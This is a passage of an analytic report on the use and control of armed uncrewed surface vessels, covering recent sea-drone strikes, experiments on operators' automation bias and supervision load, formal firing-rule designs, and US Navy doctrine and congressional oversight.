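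The command also did not disclose whether anyone could recall the boats. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the Corsair's software lets it navigate and operate when an enemy blocks communications and satellite positioning, and lets several boats coordinate an attack. If the planners used those features, a boat could have continued to the dock after losing its link, and the software could have set the different angles of approach. But an operator steering each boat by video could have produced the same footage. A co-founder of Saronic, the manufacturer, declined to give Altman any details of the Corsair's missions in the region.

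The ability to recall the boat would have mattered most if someone had noticed civilians on the dock. A boat at 35 knots covers its last kilometre in about 56 seconds, so an officer watching the overhead picture would have had that long to see them, decide and get a command through. The number of people planners should have expected there depends on the time of day. The Maritime Executive described a daylight attack, while the command's post the following day, quoted by Breaking Defense, referred to "last night's strikes", which may have meant the whole wave.

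An operator who turned a boat away would also have needed a safe place to send it, because it was carrying explosives inside an enemy harbour. Detonating it in open water, disarming it or running it aground might be reasonable, depending on what was nearby, but the command has not disclosed whether any of these options was available for the Corsairs.

Central Command's claim that this was the first American use of sea drones in combat is true only of modern ones. In August 1944, during the Allied landings in southern France, the US Navy used radio-controlled landing craft called Apex boats, each carrying four tons of TNT, to blast paths through underwater obstacles. Inside Unmanned Systems reports 54 boats and 27 control vessels. The boats worked well at one group of beaches, although one exploded and caused heavy casualties aboard the American submarine chaser *SC-1029*. At another group,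 most malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that were veering towards friendly shipping. Control failures disrupted the operation even though the targets were concrete blocks chosen in advance and nobody had to judge intent.

The choice of weapon in July was probably partly an experiment. A Corsair costs roughly $1.1 million, less than a Tomahawk missile but many times more than a guided bomb, and American aircraft were already striking the area. The Maritime Executive inferred that surface attacks on the base had become safe enough for it to serve as a testing ground. If so, the strike is weak evidence of how well the control link withstands interference, because the Iranians may have done little to disrupt it.

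### American use after July

No second attack by an American sea drone had become public by early December 2026. *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026), a review published by Military Times on 22 September, mentions only the July strike. In it, Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, warned against broad conclusions. He saw too little evidence of a meaningful change in how navies use USVs for strikes, and thought the vessels were still best suited to surveillance.

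There may have been further attacks that remain secret. In August, Central Command announced plans for Task Force Falcon Strike, a multinational unit that will use one-way attack drones in the air, on the surface and underwater. A shared unit will make differences between national rules of engagement harder to avoid. For example, a fishing vessel might cross the path of a boat that one country launched and another country's officer is steering. The announcement, as Military Times describes it, does not cover who would decide what to do in such a case.

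American USVs also patrolled during the war. Marine Link reported before the July strike that the command had confirmed using GARCs, the type of boat that later hit the *Peleliu*, for patrols. It also reported that the United States had not used unmanned vessels for offensive strikes. The patrols are therefore not evidence that an armed boat challenged or fired on anyone.

### Houthi, Iranian and Russian boats

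Houthi forces in Yemen hit the Saudi frigate *Al-Madinah* with an explosive boat in January 2017, killing two of its crew. Altman traces their boats to cruder Iranian designs. The frigate was an obvious target because it belonged to a navy that was fighting the Houthis. The Houthis later used other criteria to choose merchant ships. After their sea drone hit the bulk carrier *Tutor* in the Red Sea in June 2024, they said that the ship's owner had defied their ban on calls at Israeli ports. To make that kind of decision, someone ashore has to read company and port records. Almost nothing is public about how the Houthis steered the boat in its final approach or whether they could have stopped it.

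Marine Link reported that Iran used sea drones against tankers in the Gulf at least twice early in the 2026 war, but did not describe how Iran selected the tankers. On 29 November 2026, an American aircraft destroyed an Iranian USV that was trying to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Central Command's account in JNS's *US destroys Iranian mine-laying drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). American forces had watched Iran's Revolutionary Guards launch the vessel, so they knew whose it was, and they could destroy it without endangering a crew.

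Russia's defence ministry claimed its first successful sea-drone attack on a Ukrainian naval ship in August 2025, when a drone hit the reconnaissance vessel *Simferopol* near the mouth of the Danube. Ukraine confirmed deaths among the crew. Russia published a video of the hit but little about how the drone was controlled.

### Planned strikes and chance encounters

A one-way boat sent against a fixed target raises the same questions as a cruise missile. Planners have to establish that the target is military, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and a time, and get approval from someone authorized to give it. They can do this days in advance, with legal advice and photographs. The main additional problem is that conditions at the target may change during the hours a slow boat takes to arrive.

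The published American tests for hostile intent have had little bearing on the use of armed USVs in combat, because attackers have mostly sent these vessels against targets already chosen by name, by place or as part of an enemy's armed forces. The tests were written for situations such as patrols, in which an armed vessel meets ships that nobody has selected as targets and its operator has to judge their identity and intent.

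| Case | How the attackers chose the target | What is public about control | Main account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevastopol, October 2022 | Planned attack on a fleet in its base | Video suggests remote steering; final run undisclosed | Ukrainian video and Russia's defence ministry |
| Warships, early 2024 | Enemy warships | Control from beyond the horizon; final run undisclosed | HUR |
| Aircraft, December 2024 and May 2025 | Enemy aircraft that came within reach | Heat-seeking missiles, with no recall after launch | HUR |
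| Tankers, November and December 2025 | Particular merchant ships | Video late in the approach; recall undisclosed | Ukrainian security officials |
| Bandar Abbas, July 2026 | A fixed facility | Bow video during the final approach; recall undisclosed | Central Command |

The best-documented chance encounter of the 2026 war involved an unarmed USV. In mid-September, Central Command announced that American forces had destroyed two small Iranian boats trying to take a 25-foot Saildrone. The day before, Iranian state media had reported that two fishing boats had come under attack off Hormozgan province and that several fishermen were missing. *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats trying to steal* (Toropin, 2026) includes both accounts, which appear to describe the same event.

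Very little else about it is public. The command's first statement did not give the time, the place, the type of drone or the nature of its "forceful response", according to NDTV Profit's *Gulf Tensions*. A spokesman later identified the drone as a Saildrone. No account describes a weapon on the Saildrone, so another American unit must have fired, but the command did not name that unit or say whether anyone had warned the boats first.

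The legal basis for the shooting depends heavily on who the men were. The United States and Iran were at war, so if the men belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, American forces could attack them as enemy fighters, and the fate of the Saildrone hardly mattered. If they were fishermen who had found a strange boat, only their conduct could have justified firing. That justification would be thin. Killing them could not be defended as a way to keep secrets from an enemy, because the US military has long maintained that the technology on Saildrones is commercially available and not sensitive.

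Iran had a motive to target these craft. Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026) reported that the Revolutionary Guards had claimed, days before the shooting, to have hit a Saildrone at the entrance to the strait. The American spokesman said afterwards that all of the command's surface drones were accounted for, which is consistent with either a miss or damage. This history made it more reasonable to suspect the two boats, but it could not identify the men in them, though footage from the Saildrone's cameras might.

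When Iranian ships seized Saildrones in 2022, the United States sent crewed ships and recovered the craft without firing a shot. It was not at war with Iran, so it had more reason to avoid killing anyone. A firing rule for USVs would need to distinguish between peace and war, because an attempt to tow one away can call for a radio demand in peacetime and be treated as an enemy attack in wartime.

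On 6 October 2026, American forces destroyed a dhow, a traditional cargo or fishing vessel, that they accused of watching and targeting US Navy ships in the Gulf of Oman. *US says it destroyed Iranian-affiliated vessel conducting surveillance last week* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that crew members were safely off the dhow beforehand and does not mention a USV. A USV with a gun could have held the dhow at a distance and ordered the crew to leave, but people would have had to collect them.

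The American blockade of Iran produced many more encounters. Between 13 April and 18 June, Central Command's forces turned back more than 140 ships, disabled nine that did not comply, and let over 50 pass with humanitarian cargo, according to figures Altman quotes. Somebody had to decide whether each ship was complying. The command's summary does not attribute any of these decisions to an armed USV or describe how the crews of the nine disabled ships were warned. Detailed records of those nine encounters would be more useful for writing a USV's firing rules than more video of boats hitting docks.

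The Navy intends to use larger USVs in ways that would bring them into such encounters. Its Fighting Instructions of February 2026 assign medium vessels to "scouting, screening, and striking", Military Times reported, and a vessel that screens a carrier will meet whatever approaches the carrier. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, said that the Navy would use "Delegated Autonomy Levels" to define what a unit, "manned or unmanned", may do independently. The level depends partly on how well the unit can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and act without waiting for headquarters. His wording implies that an unmanned vessel can be a unit, which the published rules on self-defence leave open. But a vessel could do all three things well and still misread a frightened fisherman's behaviour, and the published description does not explain how the levels relate to permission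 to fire.

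## Experiments, simulations and wargames on human supervision

American policy relies on a person to notice when a supervised weapon has picked the wrong target and to stop it in time. Very few researchers have tested how well people do this with anything resembling an armed boat. The most recent experiments used pictures of aircraft, and the best naval research is 30 years old.

### When people follow a machine's wrong advice

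Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies. An operator with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or may miss a threat because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The latter were all 25 or younger and had attended university, which made them similar to the cadets. The setting was not naval. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft in a series of pictures was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and the time limit was 10 or 7 seconds. In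 most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

The key results come from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also changed more of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

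This suggests that trained people can resist bad advice, which is fairly good news for navies. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the public's 52%, which is barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for that difference, but it can't adjust for the public taking the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common.

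The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, which is close to the expected total of all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519).

The experiment could not measure what happens when the software gives no alert, because participants always had a picture to judge. An operator watching several USVs may look closely at a boat only after an alert, so a missed alert could be more dangerous than a wrong one.

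*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an earlier and much larger version of the experiment, with 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance in general and not only bias. They also compare different people rather than following anyone through training. Still, they are a reason to check whether a short introductory course makes operators too confident in the software.

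Participants also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. If operators behave the same way, they will rely on a classifier most when the video is poor and they are least able to check its output.

Other research supports some optimism about professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks like their own work. Many of the studies that found the bias used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. However, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Supervisors may therefore watch a classifier less closely if it has been right for months than if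 it failed last week.

### What surveys of officers' trust can show

Paul Lushenko has studied attitudes toward AI among serving members of the US military and, with Robert Sparrow, among cadets. His 2025 study of serving members was a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several features of an imagined case to find which ones change people's answers. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

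That attitude fits the Pentagon's policy, but it is weak evidence of how an officer will behave when using the system. The West Point experiment measured both attitudes and behaviour. Cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is more accurate than people, but their average trust in AI was almost the same, at 0.61 against the public's 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cadets nevertheless followed wrong advice about half as often as the public, and a participant's trust score did not significantly predict whether they would follow it. A navy that wants to know whether its officers will catch wrong targets should test them with wrong targets.

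### Two hostile boats among a thousand

Even an unbiased operator has a hard job when hostile boats are rare. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real classifier.

Suppose a USV meets 1,000 contacts over several weeks and 2 of them are hostile. Its classifier catches 99% of hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise about 2 correct alarms (2 × 0.99 = 1.98) and about 10 false ones (998 × 0.01 = 9.98), or 12 in all. The chance that any one alarm is right is

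1.98 ÷ (1.98 + 9.98) ≈ 0.17.

So five alarms out of six are false, although a manufacturer could truthfully call the classifier 99% accurate. If the software fired on every alarm, it would attack about ten harmless vessels to stop two hostile ones.

An operator who checks each alarm should prevent most of those mistakes. If she approved one false alarm in twelve, roughly the cadets' rate with wrong advice, the USV would still fire on nearly one harmless boat for every two hostile ones. The comparison is loose, because an officer about to kill people has more reason to be careful than a cadet looking at a picture, but may also have worse information. After a week of mostly false alarms, she might also start dismissing them, including the two real ones.

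The same classifier's alarms are right much more often when enemies are common. If 200 of the 1,000 contacts were hostile, it would raise 198 correct alarms and 8 false ones, so 96% of its alarms would be right. A navy that tested it on a range with many mock attackers would overestimate how reliable its alarms would be in a strait full of fishing boats.

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help a great deal. The USV in the original example would then raise about three alarms, and two would be right. But testers would need about 3,000 harmless contacts in a row without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, and the contacts would have to resemble the traffic where the USV will operate.

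### How many boats one person can supervise

The largest reported test of one person supervising many robots took place on land, in a programme on swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Adams and colleagues (2023) showed in the programme's field studies that one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but their measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations, cites this result to argue that people should set a mission's aims and limits, handle exceptions and give authorisation, while the aircraft control their own movements.

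Authorisation for an armed USV to fire cannot wait. A supervisor who falls behind on a search mission may only slow the search, but if the supervisor falls behind while boats are approaching several armed USVs, either the USVs fail to fire when they should, or the navy has to let the software fire without approval.

Researchers often use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can control. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a display for controlling drone fleets, describes fan-out as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, it is the time a vehicle can stay usefully active divided by the time an operator has to spend on it. If each USV needs one minute of attention in every ten, one operator can control an estimated ten USVs.

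That is an average, and the average hides the moments when several vessels need help together. If each of the ten USVs needs attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26.

An enemy would also try to make the demands on the operator coincide. In the earlier six-minute example, the operator needed 2 minutes and 45 seconds after the alert to deal with one boat. If boats approached two USVs at once, the operator would finish assessing the second boat just as it reached its target.

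The limit on how many uncrewed surface vessels one operator supervises should depend on how many might need a firing decision at once. One person might safely supervise ten on an empty ocean but only one in a busy strait. Better displays could let one person supervise more vessels because, according to FleetScape's review of earlier work, operators often have to work out what is happening from separate camera feeds, maps and status panels.

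### The Navy's research after the Vincennes

The US Navy started its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. The research covered crewed warships in crowded coastal waters, which makes it the closest of these experiments to an armed USV on patrol.

In early simulator tests, experienced officers repeatedly lost track of the situation. They confused track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first judgement of a threat after new information contradicted it, and others attributed one aircraft's actions to another.

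A team of psychologists and engineers then built a display to reduce these errors. It included an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which the *Vincennes* crew had lacked, and a picture of each aircraft's recent movements. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment and the assumptions behind it. For example, an officer who considered an aircraft a threat might see that this assessment depended on the aircraft being armed. The designers deliberately left the decision to the officers.

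In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (1996), Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested an early version of the system with eight expert Navy teams. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with the new display and two with only the team's usual equipment. In these missions, many aircraft and ships appeared in a short time, and the intentions of several were unclear.

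With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a mission, but not near the end, when the threats were more obvious. They were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or point their fire-control radars at more contacts, and some of the experts who scored the runs thought this might show sensible restraint.

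These results support the case for helping people judge instead of replacing their judgement, but eight teams is a small sample, and the experiment could not separate the effects of the different panels. The evidence that the display would prevent mistaken shots comes from the officers' own ratings. The experiment also tested officers directing a fight, which keeps them busier and more alert than someone waiting for hours in case an automatic weapon makes a mistake.

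The teams' conversations suggest another difficulty for USVs. About a fifth of their messages were to clarify details such as where a contact was or what it was doing, and the captain and the officer running the fight talked to each other more than to anyone else. A lone operator ashore would have no one nearby to correct a wrong track number. A navy could put two people at each console or give operators a display like this one, but adding a second person would reduce the saving in sailors that makes USVs attractive.

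Morrison and colleagues also report that in 94% of cases, officers recognised the situation and applied a known tactic based on their ROE. They rarely worked out a new plan. If USV operators think the same way, those without tactics written for an uncrewed vessel may fall back on what they learned aboard a destroyer, which could include firing early to protect the crew, even though a USV has none.

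### Wargames on speed and escalation

An operator who supervises one USV well may still be unable to control what happens when two sides' machines react to each other. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to examine this problem. The study was an exploratory look at AI and autonomous systems in conventional crises and was not specific to naval vessels.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. A government might likewise reduce human supervision in a crisis to show that it is serious, which complicates the idea that supervision is mainly a safety measure. For a USV, this could mean moving a person from approving each shot to watching the software fire, just when a mistake would be most dangerous. The opponent might not notice the change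 unless somebody announced it, because software can't be seen from outside.

RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. A patrol boat's crew may slow down and turn their gun away to ease tension, and a USV programmed to track the boat's distance and speed could miss the signal. According to the study, crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed forces would not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to allies.

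CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" for the feared outcome of machines pushing a crisis out of control. The RAND game shows how that might begin, but a single game cannot show how likely it is. Players know that nobody will die, and a wargame's designers decide how its machines behave. The same caution applies to *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, in which Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) compared remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles on land. They adapted the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game, so their results depend partly on the performance they assumed.

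A more useful game for this purpose would put naval officers in charge of uncrewed surface vessels during a tense peacetime patrol. Some groups would have to approve each shot, while others could only stop the software. The organisers could vary the delay in the communications link and count the mistaken shots, the attacks that got through and the times one side misread the other's attempt to back down.

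### Turning a firing rule into conditions

If supervision is unreliable, a navy could try to build the limits into the vessel. In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. It checks each proposed attack against constraints taken from the law of war and the ROE, and blocks the attack if any rule prohibits it or if no rule calls for it. If the attack passes these checks, the software estimates the damage to civilians and can select a different weapon or prevent the robot from firing.

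The Naval Postgraduate School's Ethical Control project works at an earlier stage, by writing mission orders that both officers and machines can read. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) describes orders as a series of goals, each specifying what the vessel does next if it succeeds, fails or meets an exception. Software checks the orders for gaps and contradictions before an officer approves them.

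One of the project's example missions sends an unmanned vessel to defend a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. The vessel searches, approaches, warns and, if necessary, attacks, but a person must confirm its identification of the pirates and order lethal force before it fires. A simplified version of the firing rule might look like this, with invented values. The vessel may fire only if:

1. an operator has confirmed within the last 60 seconds that the boat is hostile
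2. the boat is within 500 metres of the merchant ship
3. the vessel has broadcast two warnings, and the boat has not turned away
4. no other craft is within 200 metres of the line of fire
5. a commander has ordered lethal force, and the order has not expired.

If any condition fails, the vessel keeps tracking the boat and reports to its operator.

Specific conditions for firing are much clearer than an instruction to use good judgement. An officer can see that the vessel will hold fire if the link drops for more than a minute, and an engineer can test each condition separately. After a mistaken shot, investigators could establish which condition was wrongly judged to have been met.

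The project also could not express two of Brutzman's seven rules for a valid mission in the formal language it used. One requires that a vessel can recognise every constraint in its orders, and the other that it can achieve every goal. Without another check, consistent orders could still go to a USV whose camera cannot tell whether the line of fire is clear. In September 2020, the project was still building its example missions and preparing to test them in simulation, so its results are little evidence of performance at sea.

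### Why "hostile intent" resists translation

The pirate rule works because its first condition leaves the difficult question, whether a boat is hostile, to a human operator. A programmer might try to replace that judgement by defining a hostile boat as one that approaches at more than 25 knots, comes within a kilometre and ignores two warnings. That definition would include a water taxi running late with its radio on the wrong channel, but miss an attacker who approached at 8 knots with fishing nets on deck.

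More measurements help only up to a point. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, estimated that officers with complete information would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and infer its intent. Many of these variables have similar values for threats and non-threats. Officers generally treated an aircraft above 20,000 feet as safe and one below 10,000 feet as more suspicious, but many ordinary flights are in between. An aircraft that slows down may be lining up an attack or may have an innocent reason. Two or three such clues are not enough to establish intent, and their meaning can change with the contact's reaction to a warning.

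Machine learning could combine twelve variables better than a list of fixed limits can, but it would need many examples of real attacks to learn from, and those are rare. Somebody would also have to decide how high the estimated probability of an attack must be before the system fires. The American rules make imminence the test but don't translate it into a probability, so a programmer who chose the threshold would be setting policy, and that policy would be very different at 60% than at 90%.

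An enemy can also exploit any fixed rule. In another of Brutzman's examples, an opponent uses an electronic decoy to make a friendly hospital ship look like the source of an attack. If the swarm reacts automatically, it fires on the hospital ship. With the project's safeguards, the swarm must confirm the ship's identity and get human permission before firing, so it reports the threat and searches for the real source.

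Proponents reasonably reply that software can be useful without inferring intent. It can enforce limits that are easy to state, such as protected areas, expiry times and the need for an order, while an officer judges intent. Brutzman argues that if an officer cannot understand a mission well enough to approve it, the mission is probably badly defined. He also rules out using machine learning to apply ROE, though he accepts it as an aid to identification. Arkin adds that a robot can take more risks before firing because it has no life of its own to protect.

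This reply is convincing as long as the officer can be reached. When the link fails, a vessel following the pirate rule can no longer fire, and some commanders will want to authorise it to fire in advance. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes doing this through an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients set out the treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Before deployment, commanders would work with the system in training, exercises and simulation until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. They would then record what it may do and accept responsibility for it.

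Simulation is central to the proposal because people cannot follow some systems in real time. It would let commanders slow down a missile defence that acts in seconds and examine each decision, or speed up a patrol that lasts for months. The medical comparison is weakened by the fact that a commander, unlike a patient choosing for her own body, would be making choices about strangers, in a situation that an enemy may have arranged to fall outside the plan. Devitt offers a method but does not specify what a directive should permit, and she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for it to work.

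An advance directive is easiest to defend for incoming missiles, because captains already approve automatic fire against them beforehand. To write one for an approaching speedboat, captains would have to judge the intentions of people they have never seen. The safest instruction they could leave for a USV that has lost its link would be to retreat and hold fire, which a programmer could write without defining hostile intent.

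## Official records on why doctrine has lagged

The US Navy has squadrons of USVs, officers to command them and plans to buy dozens of larger ones. The information it had made public by early December 2026 mostly covers what the vessels are for and how it will buy them. In late October, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats* (Seck, 2026) still referred to key questions about how the Navy planned to use its uncrewed boats.

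### What the Navy has published

The *Unmanned Campaign Framework* came out in March 2021, after Congress asked how the Navy would use autonomous vessels. The strategy described the planned large USV as "a high endurance, adjunct magazine", or an extra store of missiles for the fleet, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Unveils its Long-Range Plans for Unmanned Systems* (2021). That role suggests that an officer on a crewed ship would decide when to fire, but this is an inference, not a published rule.

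Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, released his *Fighting Instructions* on 9 February 2026. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Chief of Naval Operations Unveils “Fighting Instructions” at U.S. Naval War College* (2026) describes them as a framework for how the Navy organises, trains, equips and fights. In them Caudle concedes that robotic systems have exposed "doctrinal shortfalls, organizational seams and process gaps", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy exploring options to solve its ‘unmanned dilemma’* (2026). His example concerns how the Navy decides where to base these systems and which commanders receive them, rather than rules for firing.

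In April 2026, Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's purchasing of robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, its director of surface warfare, gave a Senate subcommittee the most direct official account of how such vessels would be controlled. Their written testimony, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026), stated that crewed ships would "assure command and control" of robotic systems in the hardest combat conditions. It listed the vessels' tasks as scouting, screening, harassment and attrition. It cited "Fleet concepts of operation" as a basis for the Navy's requirements, but did not reproduce them or name who would authorise a shot. Screening and harassment could both take an armed USV close to ships that nobody has chosen as targets, where a firing rule would matter most.

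The Navy's 2022 legal handbook is also doctrine, but its position on remote command concerns a USV's legal status, not when the vessel may fire.

The lieutenants who command USV divisions, the small units that operate the vessels, are responsible for developing new tactics and procedures for using them in surface warfare, according to DVIDS's *Commander Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour*. Tactical publications are often restricted, so this work may already cover weapons release without the public knowing. Galdorisi, in *A Concept of Operations for Achieving a Navy Fleet of 500 Ships*, argues that a concept of operations "in even the most basic form, has not yet emerged". That claim is safest if limited to what the Navy has shown outsiders.

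Britain and Australia offer little for comparison, because neither the British announcement about the Royal Navy's rules of engagement nor Australia's classification manual states when an uncrewed surface vessel may fire.

### What Congress demanded and what it limited

Section 122 of the defence act for fiscal year 2021 restricted the Navy's large and medium USV programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). An earlier edition, *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2021), refers to complying with such provisions and allowing more time for "developing operational concepts and key technologies" before serial production. It also reports that the Navy requested $434.1 million for fiscal year 2022 to research and develop large unmanned vehicles and their technology. Galdorisi thinks Congress had a point in withholding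 money until it saw a concept of operations.

Congress repealed the 2021 section through the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Under the replacement, a contract for medium or large USVs must require a demonstration of 720 continuous hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair of the main propulsion or electrical systems. The demonstration may take place on land. The Navy cannot accept delivery until it certifies that the demonstration succeeded.

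Another section of the same act covered the Modular Attack Surface Craft programme, then under way. It barred the Navy from signing a construction contract for the first version until the Navy certified that the vessels would be purpose-built to operate without a crew.

Both sections concern whether a vessel can run by itself for weeks. Neither sets any condition on weapons, including when the vessel may fire, or requires a concept of operations.

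*Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) says the earlier large USVs might sometimes have carried a few crew members. A sailor aboard could have approved or refused a shot after the link failed. Under the requirement for purpose-built unmanned vessels, the Navy has to give that decision to someone elsewhere or to software.

In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed the concept of operations as a possible issue for Congress, along with the risk that large USVs might lead to miscalculation or escalation at sea. Listing these issues for legislators to consider is not a finding that the Navy has no plan.

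*Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines how the Navy develops and buys these systems. It is the public summary of a secret report from March 2025, for which GAO interviewed more than 200 officials. GAO found that turnover among senior leaders and shifting priorities had slowed the Navy. The Navy's surface, air and undersea branches also competed for money separately, although their robotic systems need much of the same technology. The Navy promised a different approach in 2021 but had not put it into practice by March 2025.

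Officials also told the auditors that unclear responsibilities were causing confusion, a problem GAO had reported in 2022. After that earlier audit, the Navy replied that it had put one programme office in charge of its uncrewed vessels. GAO objected in *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* that this left gaps in governing the whole effort, including operations. The audits are good evidence that nobody was clearly responsible for the whole effort, but weak evidence about ROE, which the public summary does not assess.

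### From the large USV to the medium one

| Programme | Vessel | Weapons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large USV | 200 to 300 feet long, 1,000 to 2,000 tons | Possibly 16 to 32 missile tubes | Merged into a new programme in 2025 |
| Medium USV | Developed from prototypes such as *Sea Hunter* and *Seahawk* | The two prototypes mainly carry surveillance equipment | Merged with the large USV |
| Modular Attack Surface Craft | Three designs based on payload, range and speed | Containers holding weapons or sensors | Navy cancelled the competition by April 2026 |
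| Medium USV Family of Systems | Commercial designs that companies must first demonstrate at sea | Containers holding sensors, relays, supplies or weapons | First vessels due in fiscal year 2027 |

The switch from built-in missile tubes to containers makes it harder to write rules for a class of vessel. A large USV with built-in tubes would always have been a missile ship, but a new medium vessel could carry spare parts on one voyage and missiles on the next. The firing rules would therefore have to depend on the payload and the mission.

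The Navy gave differing accounts of what the Modular Attack Surface Craft would do first. Its budget papers of June 2025 listed surveillance, targeting and information operations as the initial missions. A month later, its shipbuilding command announced that the craft would also attack ships and targets ashore. Both accounts could be true at different stages, but an officer drafting a concept of operations would have needed to know which missions came first.

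Gassler and Trinque testified that the cancellation was meant to save time. The Navy had concluded that industry's technology was mature enough to buy directly, without paying for another round of prototypes. It was also considering vessels that contractors would own and operate. Gassler and Trinque did not say in their testimony whether any of these vessels would carry weapons. If the vessels were armed, having civilian operators would weaken the Navy's claim that they were warships.

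The Navy now plans to buy 47 medium USVs, according to ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026).

### Who commands the vessels

Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron Three, which operates small boats called GARCs, dates from 17 May 2024 (Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet, *Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadron Three*). It gained three divisions on 22 January 2026, each under a lieutenant (Alfaro, 2026, *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31,32,33 Assume Command*). Division 32, one of the three, attacked the retired *Peleliu* six months later. A separate squadron in California handles medium USVs, and its Division 11 has existed since January 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 11 holds change of command ceremony*).

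These units needed to grow quickly. Captain Garrett Miller told a conference in January that the Navy went from four small USVs to hundreds during 2025 (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*).

The lieutenants' superiors in the Pacific surface force man, train and equip ships, then provide them to fleet commanders. Permission to use force comes through the fleet commanders' separate operational chain. A lieutenant may therefore write the tactics for a boat without any say in its ROE. Central Command reportedly ran the strike on Bandar Abbas without the Navy, which shows how separate the two chains can be.

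Caudle wants a carrier group's staff to include a commander for robotic systems, alongside its existing commanders for tasks such as air and missile defence. He told reporters in February 2026 that "we're not there yet", and DefenseScoop reported that he had thought of the idea only in the previous two weeks. Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026) reported that he was also not ready to publish a strategy for unmanned systems, because he first needed to understand the command structure.

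If the Navy creates this post, that might settle who supervises an armed USV near a carrier. The new commander would still need authority from the group's commander to fire, and would have to agree with the air defence commander on who controls a USV that carries anti-aircraft missiles.

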